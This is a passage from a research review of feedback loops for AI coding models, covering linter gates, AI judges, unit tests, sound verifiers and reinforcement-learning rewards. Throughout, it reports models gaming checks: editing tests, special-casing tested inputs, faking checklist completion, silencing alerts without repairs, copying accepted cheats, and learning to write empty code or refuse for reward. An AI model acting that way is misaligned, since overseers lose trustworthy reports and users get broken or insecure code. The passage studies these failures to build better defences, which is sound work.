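In the remaining example, which is the most serious, a user asked for an administrator shortcut and the model added a code path that skips the permission check. A general-purpose rule can hardly catch this or other missing authorization checks.

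### Whether the gate made things worse

Chen and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that a static analysis gate can increase hidden losses, from 12.5% of chains to 20.8%. Agyekum and Santos (2026) already cite this in *Does Fixing Break Security?* as a finding of the experiment.

With 96 chains per method, the percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains. If the gate had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time by the usual test for two proportions, and 18% by an exact test.

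The reviewer may also have covered only half of the chains. Some of the Semgrep rates are possible with 96 chains but not with 48, while the hidden-loss rates for all seven methods are possible with either number. If the reviewer had covered all 96 chains, the chance that all seven rates would also fit 48 is roughly 1 in 128. With 48 chains, the comparison is 10 against 6, and chance would produce such a gap about 41% of the time. Comparing the gated and ungated chain for each program and request could be more sensitive, but this requires the result for every chain.

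The proposed explanation doesn't fit the other results either. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as a sign of safety and therefore attempts larger rewrites. But the total amount of change was almost the same with the Semgrep gate as without it. The chains with a test-only gate had the most hidden losses, although they used no scanner and had 43% fewer changed lines than the ungated chains. There were fewer hidden losses when Semgrep was added to that gate. Also, a clean scan could only affect GPT-5-Nano's rewrites in this way if the model was given the result, and the paper describes the Semgrep gate as simply rejecting versions.

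The gate also had few revisions to reject. Without it, only 3.8% of GPT-5-Nano's revisions raised the number of serious alerts, or about 36 out of 960. If the gate rejected only revisions like these, at least 60 of the 96 chains ran just as they would have without it. A gate that also rejected revisions for adding minor alerts would have acted more often. To add eight chains with hidden losses, the gate would have needed a large effect in the few chains where it rejected anything.

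The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a Semgrep gate failed to prevent hidden losses. This conclusion requires only that the reviewer was right about a fair number of the flagged chains.

### How far to trust the reviewer

AI reviewers often give different answers when run again on the same code. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models examine small JavaScript programs five times each. Beyond the flaws that Snyk's analyzer reports, the models produced 161 findings, of which 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five. Snyk sells the analyzer, so it has an interest in this result, but researchers elsewhere found similar inconsistency. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes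 ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library, that each reported between 125 and 147 problems. Of the 243 locations reported across the ten scans, only 56 appeared in every scan.

Chen and colleagues argue that their measure is robust because it compares two counts by the same reviewer and records only whether the number went up. Taking the difference cancels a constant bias, such as a habit of reporting two problems too many, but not random variation, which affects both counts. Reducing the result to a yes or no can make this worse. If the reviewer reports three problems in the first version and four in the last, the whole chain counts as a loss, even if the only addition is a problem the reviewer missed the first time.

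The noise is probably not overwhelming, though. Programs also changed a great deal under the full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system, yet the reviewer reported a rise in only 2.1% of chains. If random variation often produced false rises, some should have appeared there too. However, the average count fell under that system, which makes a false rise less likely. Models also differ in consistency. In the tests by Tal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort had only five extra findings, all of which appeared in more than one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same setting had 60, most of which appeared in only one run. Chen and colleagues could have measured the noise directly by having their reviewer examine the same unchanged programs twice.

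### Locking protections in place

Before each revision, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS looks for pieces of code that security depends on, which Chen and colleagues call anchors. It searches for function names with prefixes such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and for typical defensive code, such as a line that raises a permission error. It also traces data back from dangerous operations, such as database queries, to find functions that guard those operations. This can catch guards with unusual names, such as `isSafePath`. Some anchors are general requirements, for example that every SQL query must use placeholders.

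The model then writes a new version with the anchors as constraints, and the version has to get through four gates:

1. It passes all the tests.
2. Semgrep reports no more serious alerts than before.
3. The change stays within a size limit.
4. The important anchors are still there.

When a gate rejects a version, the model receives a report on what failed and where. If the same mistake recurs, the system turns it into a general lesson, such as not to delete functions whose names contain "validate", and includes it in later rounds. After too many failed attempts, the system keeps the old version and moves on to the next request. If the model needs to move protected code, it can request a transfer of the anchor, and the system checks that the replacement covers what the original did.

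So the full system is both a gate and a source of feedback, which brings back the risk that a model will silence a warning without fixing the flaw. The paper describes function anchors as recording the name, parameters and return type. A model could therefore empty the body of `validate_user_input` without breaking that anchor, and the change would go undetected unless a test or another anchor caught it. The reviewer read the code itself, so the low rate of hidden losses suggests that this was rare.

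The 2.1% corresponds to 2 of 96 chains, compared with 12 without a gate. Chance would produce such a gap about 1% of the time. If the reviewer covered 48 chains, the counts are 1 and 6, and that probability rises to about 11%. The evidence for the remedy is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Semgrep gate did harm, but the remedy still needs a larger test.

Part of the benefit could come from making fewer changes, because an unchanged program loses nothing. The system completed 77% of the requested changes and gave up on the rest. But if hidden losses fell in proportion to completed requests, their rate would drop only from 12.5% to about 9.6%.

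Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes.

| Parts in use | Requests completed | Rejected versions later fixed | Chains with more serious alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| anchors as advice, no gates | 100% | – | 2.5% |
| gates only | 72.4% | 20.8% | 0% |
| anchors and gates | 66.2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| anchors, gates and lessons | 77.1% | 52.7% | 0% |

Lessons from rejected versions more than doubled the share of rejections that the model could fix. Without them, the system gave up on a third of all requests. But the comparison leaves out the rate of hidden losses, which the anchors are supposed to reduce, so it can't show whether the 2.1% is due to the anchors, the size limit or the lessons. It also seems to use fewer programs than the main experiment, since the completion rates for the three gated versions match whole numbers of rounds out of 210, but not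 out of the 960 in a full set of chains.

### Repairs that undo earlier repairs

Linter feedback can also lead to new failures over several rounds of revision, even when the only goal is to clear alerts. Agyekum and Santos studied this using the linter Checkov on Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for 458 tasks and revised them for up to five rounds, using error messages from Checkov and Terraform's own validator. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, at least one security check that had passed in one version failed in the next.

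Many of these cases are ambiguous, because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If a configuration has two storage buckets and only one is encrypted, the encryption check passes for one and fails for the other. Agyekum and Santos therefore did a second count, limited to checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, which happened in 3.3% of runs. This stricter count misses real losses, such as one of two encrypted buckets losing its encryption. Both rates also include runs that could not have shown a loss, since at least a quarter of the runs had no two successive versions with Checkov results.

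Larger rewrites carried more risk. By the looser count, the model changed an average of 140 lines in rounds with a loss and 54 in other rounds. In 79% of the rounds with a loss, it added, removed or replaced whole components. But Chen and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.07 to 0.16, depending on the kind of request) between the amount of change and the growth in alerts. They compared whole chains of general-purpose code instead of single rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

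About 37% of the lost checks passed again later in the run, usually in the next round. Studies that report the score of the best version so far can't show these losses and recoveries, because that score never falls. In these experiments, the actual pass rate fell from 83.4% in round four to 82.6% in round five.

Agyekum and Santos attribute part of the problem to the feedback, which lists the checks that fail but not the ones that already pass. They suggest warning the model when a repair breaks a passing check and locking the settings that passing checks depend on, but they haven't tested either idea.

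## Experiments with loops around judges, tests and verifiers

Checkers other than linters can also guide a loop. A second language model can judge the work, unit tests can run the program on chosen inputs, and a sound analyzer or proof checker can show that an error is impossible on any input. A pass from an AI judge is the weakest evidence of good work and a proof is the strongest, although a proof covers only the property it states.

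### Essays that improved mainly in the judge's scores

In July 2024, Pan and colleagues showed that scores can rise in a loop without quality improving. A model revised each of 23 human-written college application essays for five rounds. Another copy of the same model scored every version and suggested improvements. The rubric used scores from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score. Three human readers scored every version with the same rubric, and no reader saw more than one version from the same chain of revisions.

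With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the readers' scores also rose in the later rounds. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where GPT-3.5's scores and the readers' scores both rose steadily, and it is the part that most resembles a linter's rules.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the revisions drift toward essays that both overrate. One of their controls makes this doubtful. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. The judge's overrating therefore didn't come from a flaw in how GPT-3.5 scores an unfamiliar essay. More likely, the judge's standards shifted as the conversation filled with its own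 advice and the author's revisions.

The gap was clear when the author and the judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. With only 23 essays in each setting, this is weak evidence that giving the author and the judge different contexts prevents the problem.

A linter's rules are fixed, so they can't shift in this way. Their errors are there from the start, and a loop does harm only if it produces code that triggers those errors.

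### How feedback uncovers shortcuts

Feedback can help a model find such errors. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (October 2024) tested what they call in-context reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, sees its reward, reflects on how to increase it, and tries again in the same conversation, with no change to its weights. In one task, the model could earn the full reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research tasks looked finished.

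GPT-4o-mini never found the shortcut in 10,000 single attempts without feedback, but it did in 2% of 512 runs with feedback. If each run allowed up to ten attempts, as in the study's other tests of this model, they contained at most about half as many attempts in total, so the difference came from the reward and the reflection rather than the number of tries. More capable models found the shortcut more often, in up to 97% of runs.

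Two features of this task limit what it implies for linters. The model could get a high reward only by cheating, whereas most alerts on real flaws can be cleared by fixing the flaw. The model could also edit the file that determined its reward. The closest equivalent is a repair loop in which the model can change the linter's settings or add suppressions. A developer can prevent this by blocking the model from editing the settings and counting each new suppression as an alert.

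### Later work on AI judges

Newer experiments show that AI judges can be far too generous even before any optimization. In one part of Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote programs and then judged them without running them. Only 30% of the programs were correct, but the model accepted about 45% of the wrong ones. Zhou also gives a formula for how far a judge's pass rate exceeds the true success rate:

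```
gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted
      − accuracy × share of right answers rejected
```

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so a lenient judge does the most damage on tasks where the model usually fails. The same inflation appears when a system samples several answers and keeps the one the judge prefers, with no training involved. (Zhou's main results come from training against the judge, which makes the problem much worse.)

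Zhou's most successful remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before it uses the one under review. On school mathematics problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problems itself, as it could for about 93% of these. It is also harder to apply to code, because two correct programs may look completely different. The nearest equivalent is probably a judge that writes tests from the task description before it reads the program.

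A judge can still help by rejecting bad revisions. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compares a loop in which a judge must approve each revision with one that keeps every revision. The loop with the judge had a win rate of up to 72.5%, and its advantage grew with the number of rounds.

The software around a judge can fail too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop meant to improve the instructions of a model that rates code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The model's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for each quality being rated. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop kept the placeholder. A linter loop makes the same mistake when it treats a file as clean even though the linter could not parse it.

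Wahi concludes that mechanical checks should be able to overrule an AI judge, but never the reverse. This is a good argument for using a linter as a gate, but in this example the mechanical part of the system caused the failure. A simple check that the reply contains ratings would have caught it.

Loops that revise a model's instructions also affect every later answer, even though no weights change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a prompt revision that raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in finding defects did not change. A repair loop that saves its lessons in a shared instruction file could spread a bad habit in the same way, though developers can read and undo edits to a text file much more easily than a change in weights.

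### Tests that contradict the task

A unit test runs the program on an input and compares the result with an expected one. A cosmetic edit can't make a failing test pass, just as it can't remove a counterexample in program synthesis. But a test covers only the inputs its writer chose, and the expected result may be wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses wrong tests to measure cheating. It contains two altered versions of each of 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software issues from SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. The instructions tell the model to follow the written task and to stop if a test contradicts it, so passing all the tests counts as cheating. The model can submit up to ten times and gets feedback on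 which tests failed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, with and without the option for the model to end the run by asking for human help.

| Model | Cheating rate | With the option to ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | a much smaller drop than for the other two |
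| o3 | 49% | 12% |

Some of the cheats have close parallels in linter loops. Models edited the tests, much as a model might suppress an alert. They also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, which is like silencing an alert without fixing the flaw. In one example, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

Averaged over all the models, repeated attempts with feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. If a cheat does as much harm as an honest pass does good, the extra attempts are worthwhile when fewer than 37.5% of tasks have contradictory tests. If a cheat does ten times as much harm, that limit drops to about 6%. Some passes on the original tasks may also be cheats, which would lower both limits.

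The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Hiding a linter's rules would be less effective, since many are public and a model may know them from training.

These rates don't predict how often models silence ordinary alerts, because most alerts can be cleared by fixing the flaw. They are more relevant to alerts that every correct program triggers, such as the one about the network setting on BaxBench, where the models usually followed the alert and broke the program.

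Models respond similarly to wrong tests that they can't edit. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected results of two visible tests in each of 184 programming problems. After each attempt, the model saw one failing test, which might be right or wrong. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after receiving feedback, as measured by hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over successive rounds, although it improved steadily when the tests were correct.

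Obvious cheating was rare in most of these models. In 40% to 70% of the bad revisions, the model reinterpreted the task so that the wrong test seemed to make sense. Such reinterpretation resembles the overcompliance that Lunghi and colleagues found with false alarms. It is harder to spot than code that handles one input as a special case, because the revised program may look like a reasonable solution to a slightly different task.

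### Patches that pass only the visible tests

A loop can fit a program too closely to its tests even when nobody has tampered with them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 449 real issues in Python projects. A model wrote a patch for each issue, and a model-based test generator wrote a test from the issue's description. If the patch failed the test, a loop revised the patch, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds. The patch counted as resolving the issue if it passed the project's own tests, which were kept out of the loop.

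With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible test before the loop, and 50 of these (22%) failed the hidden evaluation. For the other 220 issues, the loop produced 22 more patches that passed the visible test, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden evaluation. One of the remaining eight had been correct before the loop, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so its net gain was five resolved issues.

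The jump from 22% to 64% could have happened without the model learning to cheat. As in the round-by-round model of easy and hard cases, the patches that entered the loop were the difficult ones. In these cases, the patch and the test also disagreed. The test must sometimes have been wrong, and revising a correct patch to satisfy a wrong test makes the patch worse.

Giving the model less information did little to prevent this. When the model learned only whether the test had passed, the loop produced 14 passes, eight of which failed the hidden evaluation. In this small sample, the share of false passes stayed about as high as with more detailed feedback, and there were fewer real repairs. The result matters for linters because withholding the rule and the line number is a similar way to try to prevent silencing.

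How often patches overfit depends strongly on the system. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counts patches that pass an agent's own test but fail the real tests. The rate was 17% to 26% for SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, and 4% to 5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence.

Hidden tests are better evidence than visible ones, but they also miss flaws. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis in which incorrect patches that passed the benchmark's tests inflated success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a patch can pass the existing tests and leave the vulnerable behavior in place. A linter therefore complements tests only where its rules cover flaws that the tests miss.

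### What an accepted cheat does to the next agent

The experiments so far concern models working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when coding agents can see each other's work. The agents received ImpossibleBench problems with one wrong test. Their instructions forbade special cases for test inputs and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and none changed any model's weights.

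When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw the record cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The size of the effect depends on the setup. In another experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the record contained such a submission, and 44% did when it didn't.

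An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both how to cheat and that cheating works. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label on the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In a test with an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. So approval made cheating more likely, but many agents cheated even without it.

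A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted". Agents also carried the behavior over to a new problem in the same conversation, where the cheating rate was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%.

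Cheating rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A high rate in one model is therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

For linters, the closest equivalent to the shared record is a project's existing code. If it contains error handlers with useless assignments that have passed the linter, an agent that reads them sees that the method works and has been accepted in the project. Nobody has tested whether this increases silencing, and the effect would probably be smaller than in Vaid's experiments, where no honest program could pass. But even one sentence in the instructions had an effect there. When it stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty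 team record and no such sentence. Prompts in repair loops often contain something similar, such as an instruction to continue until no alerts remain.

### A sound analyzer and a harness that a model writes

Sound analyzers are often too slow or too imprecise for a large program. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present EVIDENT, a system that has a model prepare a smaller program for the analyzer. EVIDENT sorts existing alerts into false alarms that developers can ignore and alerts they should inspect, but it doesn't repair code.

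For each alert, the model writes a harness, a short C program that sets up the necessary data and then calls the suspicious code. The analyzer Frama-C/Eva examines the harness and tracks all the values that each variable could have. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if Eva proves that the error can't occur in the harness. This simplified example from an Android sound driver shows what can go wrong:

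```c
int items[16];
long value = input_from_user;
if (value > 16) return ERROR;
int n = value;                   // keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = next_input();
```

An attacker can bypass the check meant to keep `n` at 16 or below by supplying the negative number −(2³² − 17), which passes the check and becomes 17 when the program stores it in the shorter variable. The loop then writes past the end of the array. An earlier AI-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug. If a model writes a harness that limits the input to 0 through 16, a reasonable range in normal use, Eva correctly proves that the harness is safe, but the real bug goes undetected.

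EVIDENT lets each numerical input take any value in the full range of its C type, rather than letting the model choose the values. Automatic checks then test whether the harness narrows that range before calling the driver, whether the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and whether it skips part of the path that the original alert described. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and revises the harness.

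Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 alerts from Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. The table shows GPT-5.5's results when they relaxed the restrictions.

| Setup | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 102 | 0 |
| full input ranges, but no checks on the harness | 99 | 1 |
| model chooses the inputs, no checks on the harness | 116 | 9 |
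| full system, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

Letting the model choose the inputs led to nine missed bugs, eight of them because the ranges were too narrow. That setup also dismissed 14 more false alarms than the full system did, so ranking the setups by dismissed alerts would have favored the most dangerous one. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it was given Eva's results but still dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers.

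Systems that leave the whole judgment to a model dismissed more real bugs. With GPT-5.5, the AI-based filter BugLens dismissed 14 and the coding agent Codex dismissed 18, or 11 when the prompt stressed caution. BugLens was still more accurate than EVIDENT, 76.5% against 71%, because it dismissed more false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a missed bug in a driver is usually far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

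The full system also missed no bugs with three other models. Even if the bugs were independent, zero misses out of 40 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. They probably aren't independent, since 39 of them come from one detector's alerts on two groups of drivers. The loop also revises a harness until it passes checks that cover only known kinds of mistakes, and Li and colleagues assume that the model isn't trying to evade these checks.

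EVIDENT could help before a linter loop starts, because false alarms caused much of the damage in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues. But its results concern memory and integer errors in C, for which a sound analyzer exists, and don't extend to flaws such as missing permission checks.

### Correct proofs of weak specifications

As the sorting example from program synthesis shows, a bad program can pass even a sound checker if the specification allows it. The usual notation for a specification is the Hoare triple, which Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, use to define program verification:

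```
{precondition} program {postcondition}
```

A Hoare triple means that if the precondition holds at the start and the program finishes, the postcondition holds at the end. Akhond and colleagues gave models triples for programs with loops and asked for the invariant missing from each proof, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. The theorem prover Z3 checks that the invariant follows from the precondition, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition.

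A model can't pass Z3's checks with a trivial invariant. "True" holds on every pass through the loop but doesn't imply a meaningful postcondition, while "false" implies any postcondition but doesn't follow from a precondition that some input satisfies. In the best setup, a model found a valid invariant for 78% of the problems. When told why its invariants failed, the model repaired at most 16% of them. These were 2024 models, and newer ones should do better. The failures did no hidden damage, because a rejected invariant leaves the program unproved rather than reported as correct.

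This protection depends on a specification that the model can't change and that says enough. The row-counting function that GPT-4o broke meets the following one:

```
{the table exists}  n = count_rows(table)  {n is None or n ≥ 0}
```

The broken function always returns `None`, so a proof of this triple would be correct but useless. The postcondition has to require that `n` equals the number of rows. A precondition can also be too narrow. The harness that limits the driver's input to values from 0 to 16 in effect adds such a precondition, so Eva's proof doesn't apply to the attacker's negative number. Because the triple covers only runs that finish, a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, much as an empty program satisfies every linter rule.

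With a sound verifier, the remaining errors lie in what the specification leaves out or assumes. If a model writes both the program and the specification, it can pass verification by weakening the specification, just as some models in ImpossibleBench edited the tests. Something other than the model has to determine what must be proved and under which assumptions. In EVIDENT, the model cannot change the input ranges, which come from the driver's own C types, or the path to check, which comes from the original alert.

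## Experiments that train a model on the checker's verdict

The loops described so far changed a program, a prompt or a conversation. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, using a reward computed from the checker's report. Deng and colleagues trained small models to imitate cleaned-up programs, but reinforcement learning gives the model no examples to imitate. It makes anything that raises the reward more common, whether or not it improves the code.

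### From a report to a reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present a system called REAL that combines two checks:

```
clean    = 1 if the detector reports nothing, otherwise 0
function = share of unit tests that the program passes
reward   = α × clean + (1 − α) × function
reward   = −1 if the program does not run
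```

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and is presumably one half, since the paper's overview describes the reward as an average of the two parts. For security tasks, Yao and colleagues built their own detector, which traces data from sources to sinks as CodeQL does. For general programming tasks they used Mypy, a checker that reports missing or inconsistent types in Python code.

The formula includes tests because in an early attempt, when clean reports were the only source of reward, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. With both parts, a program that runs but does nothing useful earns at most 0.5, which is also what a program earns if it passes every test but has one flagged flaw. GPT-4o's broken row-counting function catches its own database error, so it runs without crashing and would score about as well as the working original.

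A program that passes its tests earns the full reward whether the model avoided the flaw or only wrote it in a form the detector misses. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this does in training. Suppose a model answers a risky task with secure code 30% of the time, with flawed code that escapes the detector 10% of the time, and with flagged code 60% of the time. All of the programs work. Counting only the clean-report part, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.4. In a simple version of the algorithm, each kind of answer has one adjustable weight, which moves in proportion to

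```
frequency × (reward − average reward)
```

The weight for secure code rises by 0.18 and the weight for undetected flaws by 0.06, while the weight for flagged code falls by 0.24. Secure code gains more than undetected flaws only because it was already more common. If their starting frequencies were swapped, undetected flaws would gain more. A real model's answers share parameters, so its training would not follow these figures exactly, but the reward still does not favor a repair over a silenced alert.

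The formula also shows that a reward has no effect if every program gets the same one. Sijwali and Saha (2026) ran into this problem in *SecureCodeRL*, using a small model and a reward based 60% on function and 40% on Bandit's verdict. In their pilot evaluation, with 20 tasks for each version of the model, Bandit reported nothing on any program, so its part of the reward didn't distinguish the versions. Only one version passed any tests, and it did so on a single task.

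Many of those clean reports came from code that Bandit couldn't parse. One version wrote valid Python for only 15% of the tasks and still counted as 100% clean. In the larger benchmark that Sijwali and Saha ran beforehand, the least capable model, StarCoder2-7B, solved 1.3% of the problems and had the highest clean rate, 99.7%. DeepSeek-6.7B solved 14.3% and had a clean rate of 96.3%. REAL gives programs that don't run a penalty of −1, so code that Bandit can't parse gets no credit for being clean.

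### What REAL achieved, and who kept score

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. The table shows results for the largest, with 7 billion weights, on new tasks from two security benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests, the percentage that had no detected flaw, and the percentage that met both conditions.

| Reward in training | SecCodePLT+ (164 tasks) | SafeSQL (85 tasks) |
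|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 |
| tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 |
| clean report only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 |
| both (REAL) | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 |

Training on the combined reward more than doubled the joint score on SecCodePLT+ compared with training on either part alone. For SafeSQL, training on tests alone raised the share of working programs by 22 points, but the share without a detected injection flaw fell from 88.2% to 5.9%.

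The clean-report-only rows show no collapse into empty programs for the 7-billion-weight model, whose programs worked about as often as before. On general programming tasks, however, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, fell from 19.7% working programs to 4.4%, while 99.8% of its programs had a clean report. How far a model exploits a one-sided reward therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and one run without collapse doesn't show that such a reward is safe.

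The detector that provided the training reward also scored the security of the model's code. The functional results are independent of it because they come from running tests on tasks outside the training set, but the security results show only that the model learned to satisfy this detector on new tasks. Yao and colleagues tuned the detector to report too many flaws rather than too few, so it should miss fewer real ones. But it uses rules of thumb to determine whether a program has made an input safe, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover every kind of weakness.

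Both benchmarks come with security tests for every task, and Yao and colleagues used those tests as an alternative source of reward. On SecCodePLT+, the detector found no flaw in 47.0% of the programs from a model trained on the security tests, compared with 82.9% for REAL. Yao and colleagues conclude that the detector is the better source of reward. But this comparison favors REAL, because it was trained on the same detector that graded the programs. Grading both models with the security tests would have been more informative, because those tests are independent of the detector.

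Yao and colleagues also follow one database task through the training of their smallest model. The first version of the code inserts user input directly into the query and wrongly combines two conditions with AND instead of OR. A later version uses placeholders but still has the wrong condition, and the final version gets both right. Across training, the clean-report reward leveled off before the test reward did. Stopping training when the reports became clean would have produced secure queries that returned the wrong rows.

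### What different rewards pay for

Other researchers found the same empty-code shortcut and blocked it in different ways. The table applies four published formulas to the same four outcomes. The formulas use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Outcome | REAL | PurpCode | SecCoderX | Code-quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works, flaw repaired | 1 | 1 | about 8 | 1 |
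| works, flaw hidden from the checker | 1 | 1 | about 8 | 1 |
| works, flaw reported | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.64 |
| short and useless, nothing reported | 0.5 | 1 | −3 | 0.7 |

The SecCoderX values apply when the repaired and hidden versions keep the original's length and structure. The last column applies when the reported flaw has medium severity.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, first trained a model to reason through security rules and then applied reinforcement learning, with Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru checking the code. Under their original reward, the model learned that writing no code is always secure. In the revised version, a response to a secure-coding task earns the full reward only if it contains code and CodeGuru finds no flaw of medium or higher severity. A refusal without code earns 0.8, because some requests are malicious and the model should refuse them.

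Because refusing earns 0.8, a model that expects its code to pass CodeGuru less than 80% of the time gets a higher average reward by declining the task. Liu and colleagues counter this by mixing in harmless security questions, where a judge marks down unnecessary refusals, and they report that such refusals became less common. Useless code can also be rewarded. The secure-coding reward doesn't depend on whether the program does its task, so a program that only prints a one-line greeting would earn full marks. Separate programming tasks with tests discourage this only indirectly, by rewarding working code on those tasks.

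CodeGuru also influenced which tasks the model trained on. Liu and colleagues collected about 92,000 pieces of possibly vulnerable code, kept the 7,288 in which an analyzer confirmed a flaw, and had a model turn those into tasks. This filtering makes each reward more reliable, but flaws that the analyzers can't recognize had little chance of entering the training. CodeGuru was also one of the checkers used in the evaluation. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on outside benchmarks, whose code they had kept out of the training data.

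Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyzer with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. They argue that analyzers are too slow for this kind of training, cover too few weaknesses and often need code that compiles. Their system, SecCoderX, has no unit tests either. It compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training:

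```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The format score is 1 if the code is properly marked as code, and the security score is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 for somewhat larger cuts, and −2 for anything beyond that. The similarity score measures how similar the two syntax trees are, from 0 to 1.

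This discourages empty code, which scores −3 compared with 2 for the flawed original, but it also discourages honest repairs that need a redesign. Removing `eval` from a short calculator means writing a parser, which can easily make the program more than 50% longer. If the similarity were 0.5, that repair would score −5, so the model would do better to leave the vulnerability in place. The formula also fails to prevent subtler evasion. Replacing `pass` with a useless assignment changes neither the number of lines nor much of the tree, so this version scores about 8 if the detector misses the swallowed error.

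On four sets of labeled code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Training does not penalize the flaws it misses, small bugs that break the program without changing its structure, or failures that were already in the original.

SecCoderX has better outside evidence than REAL, because Wu and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks not used in the reward. Their main measure scores each secure program by how well it works. It rose by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points on the three models they trained, which they report as a relative improvement of about 10%. Two older training methods lowered the measure on every model, mostly because the resulting code no longer worked.

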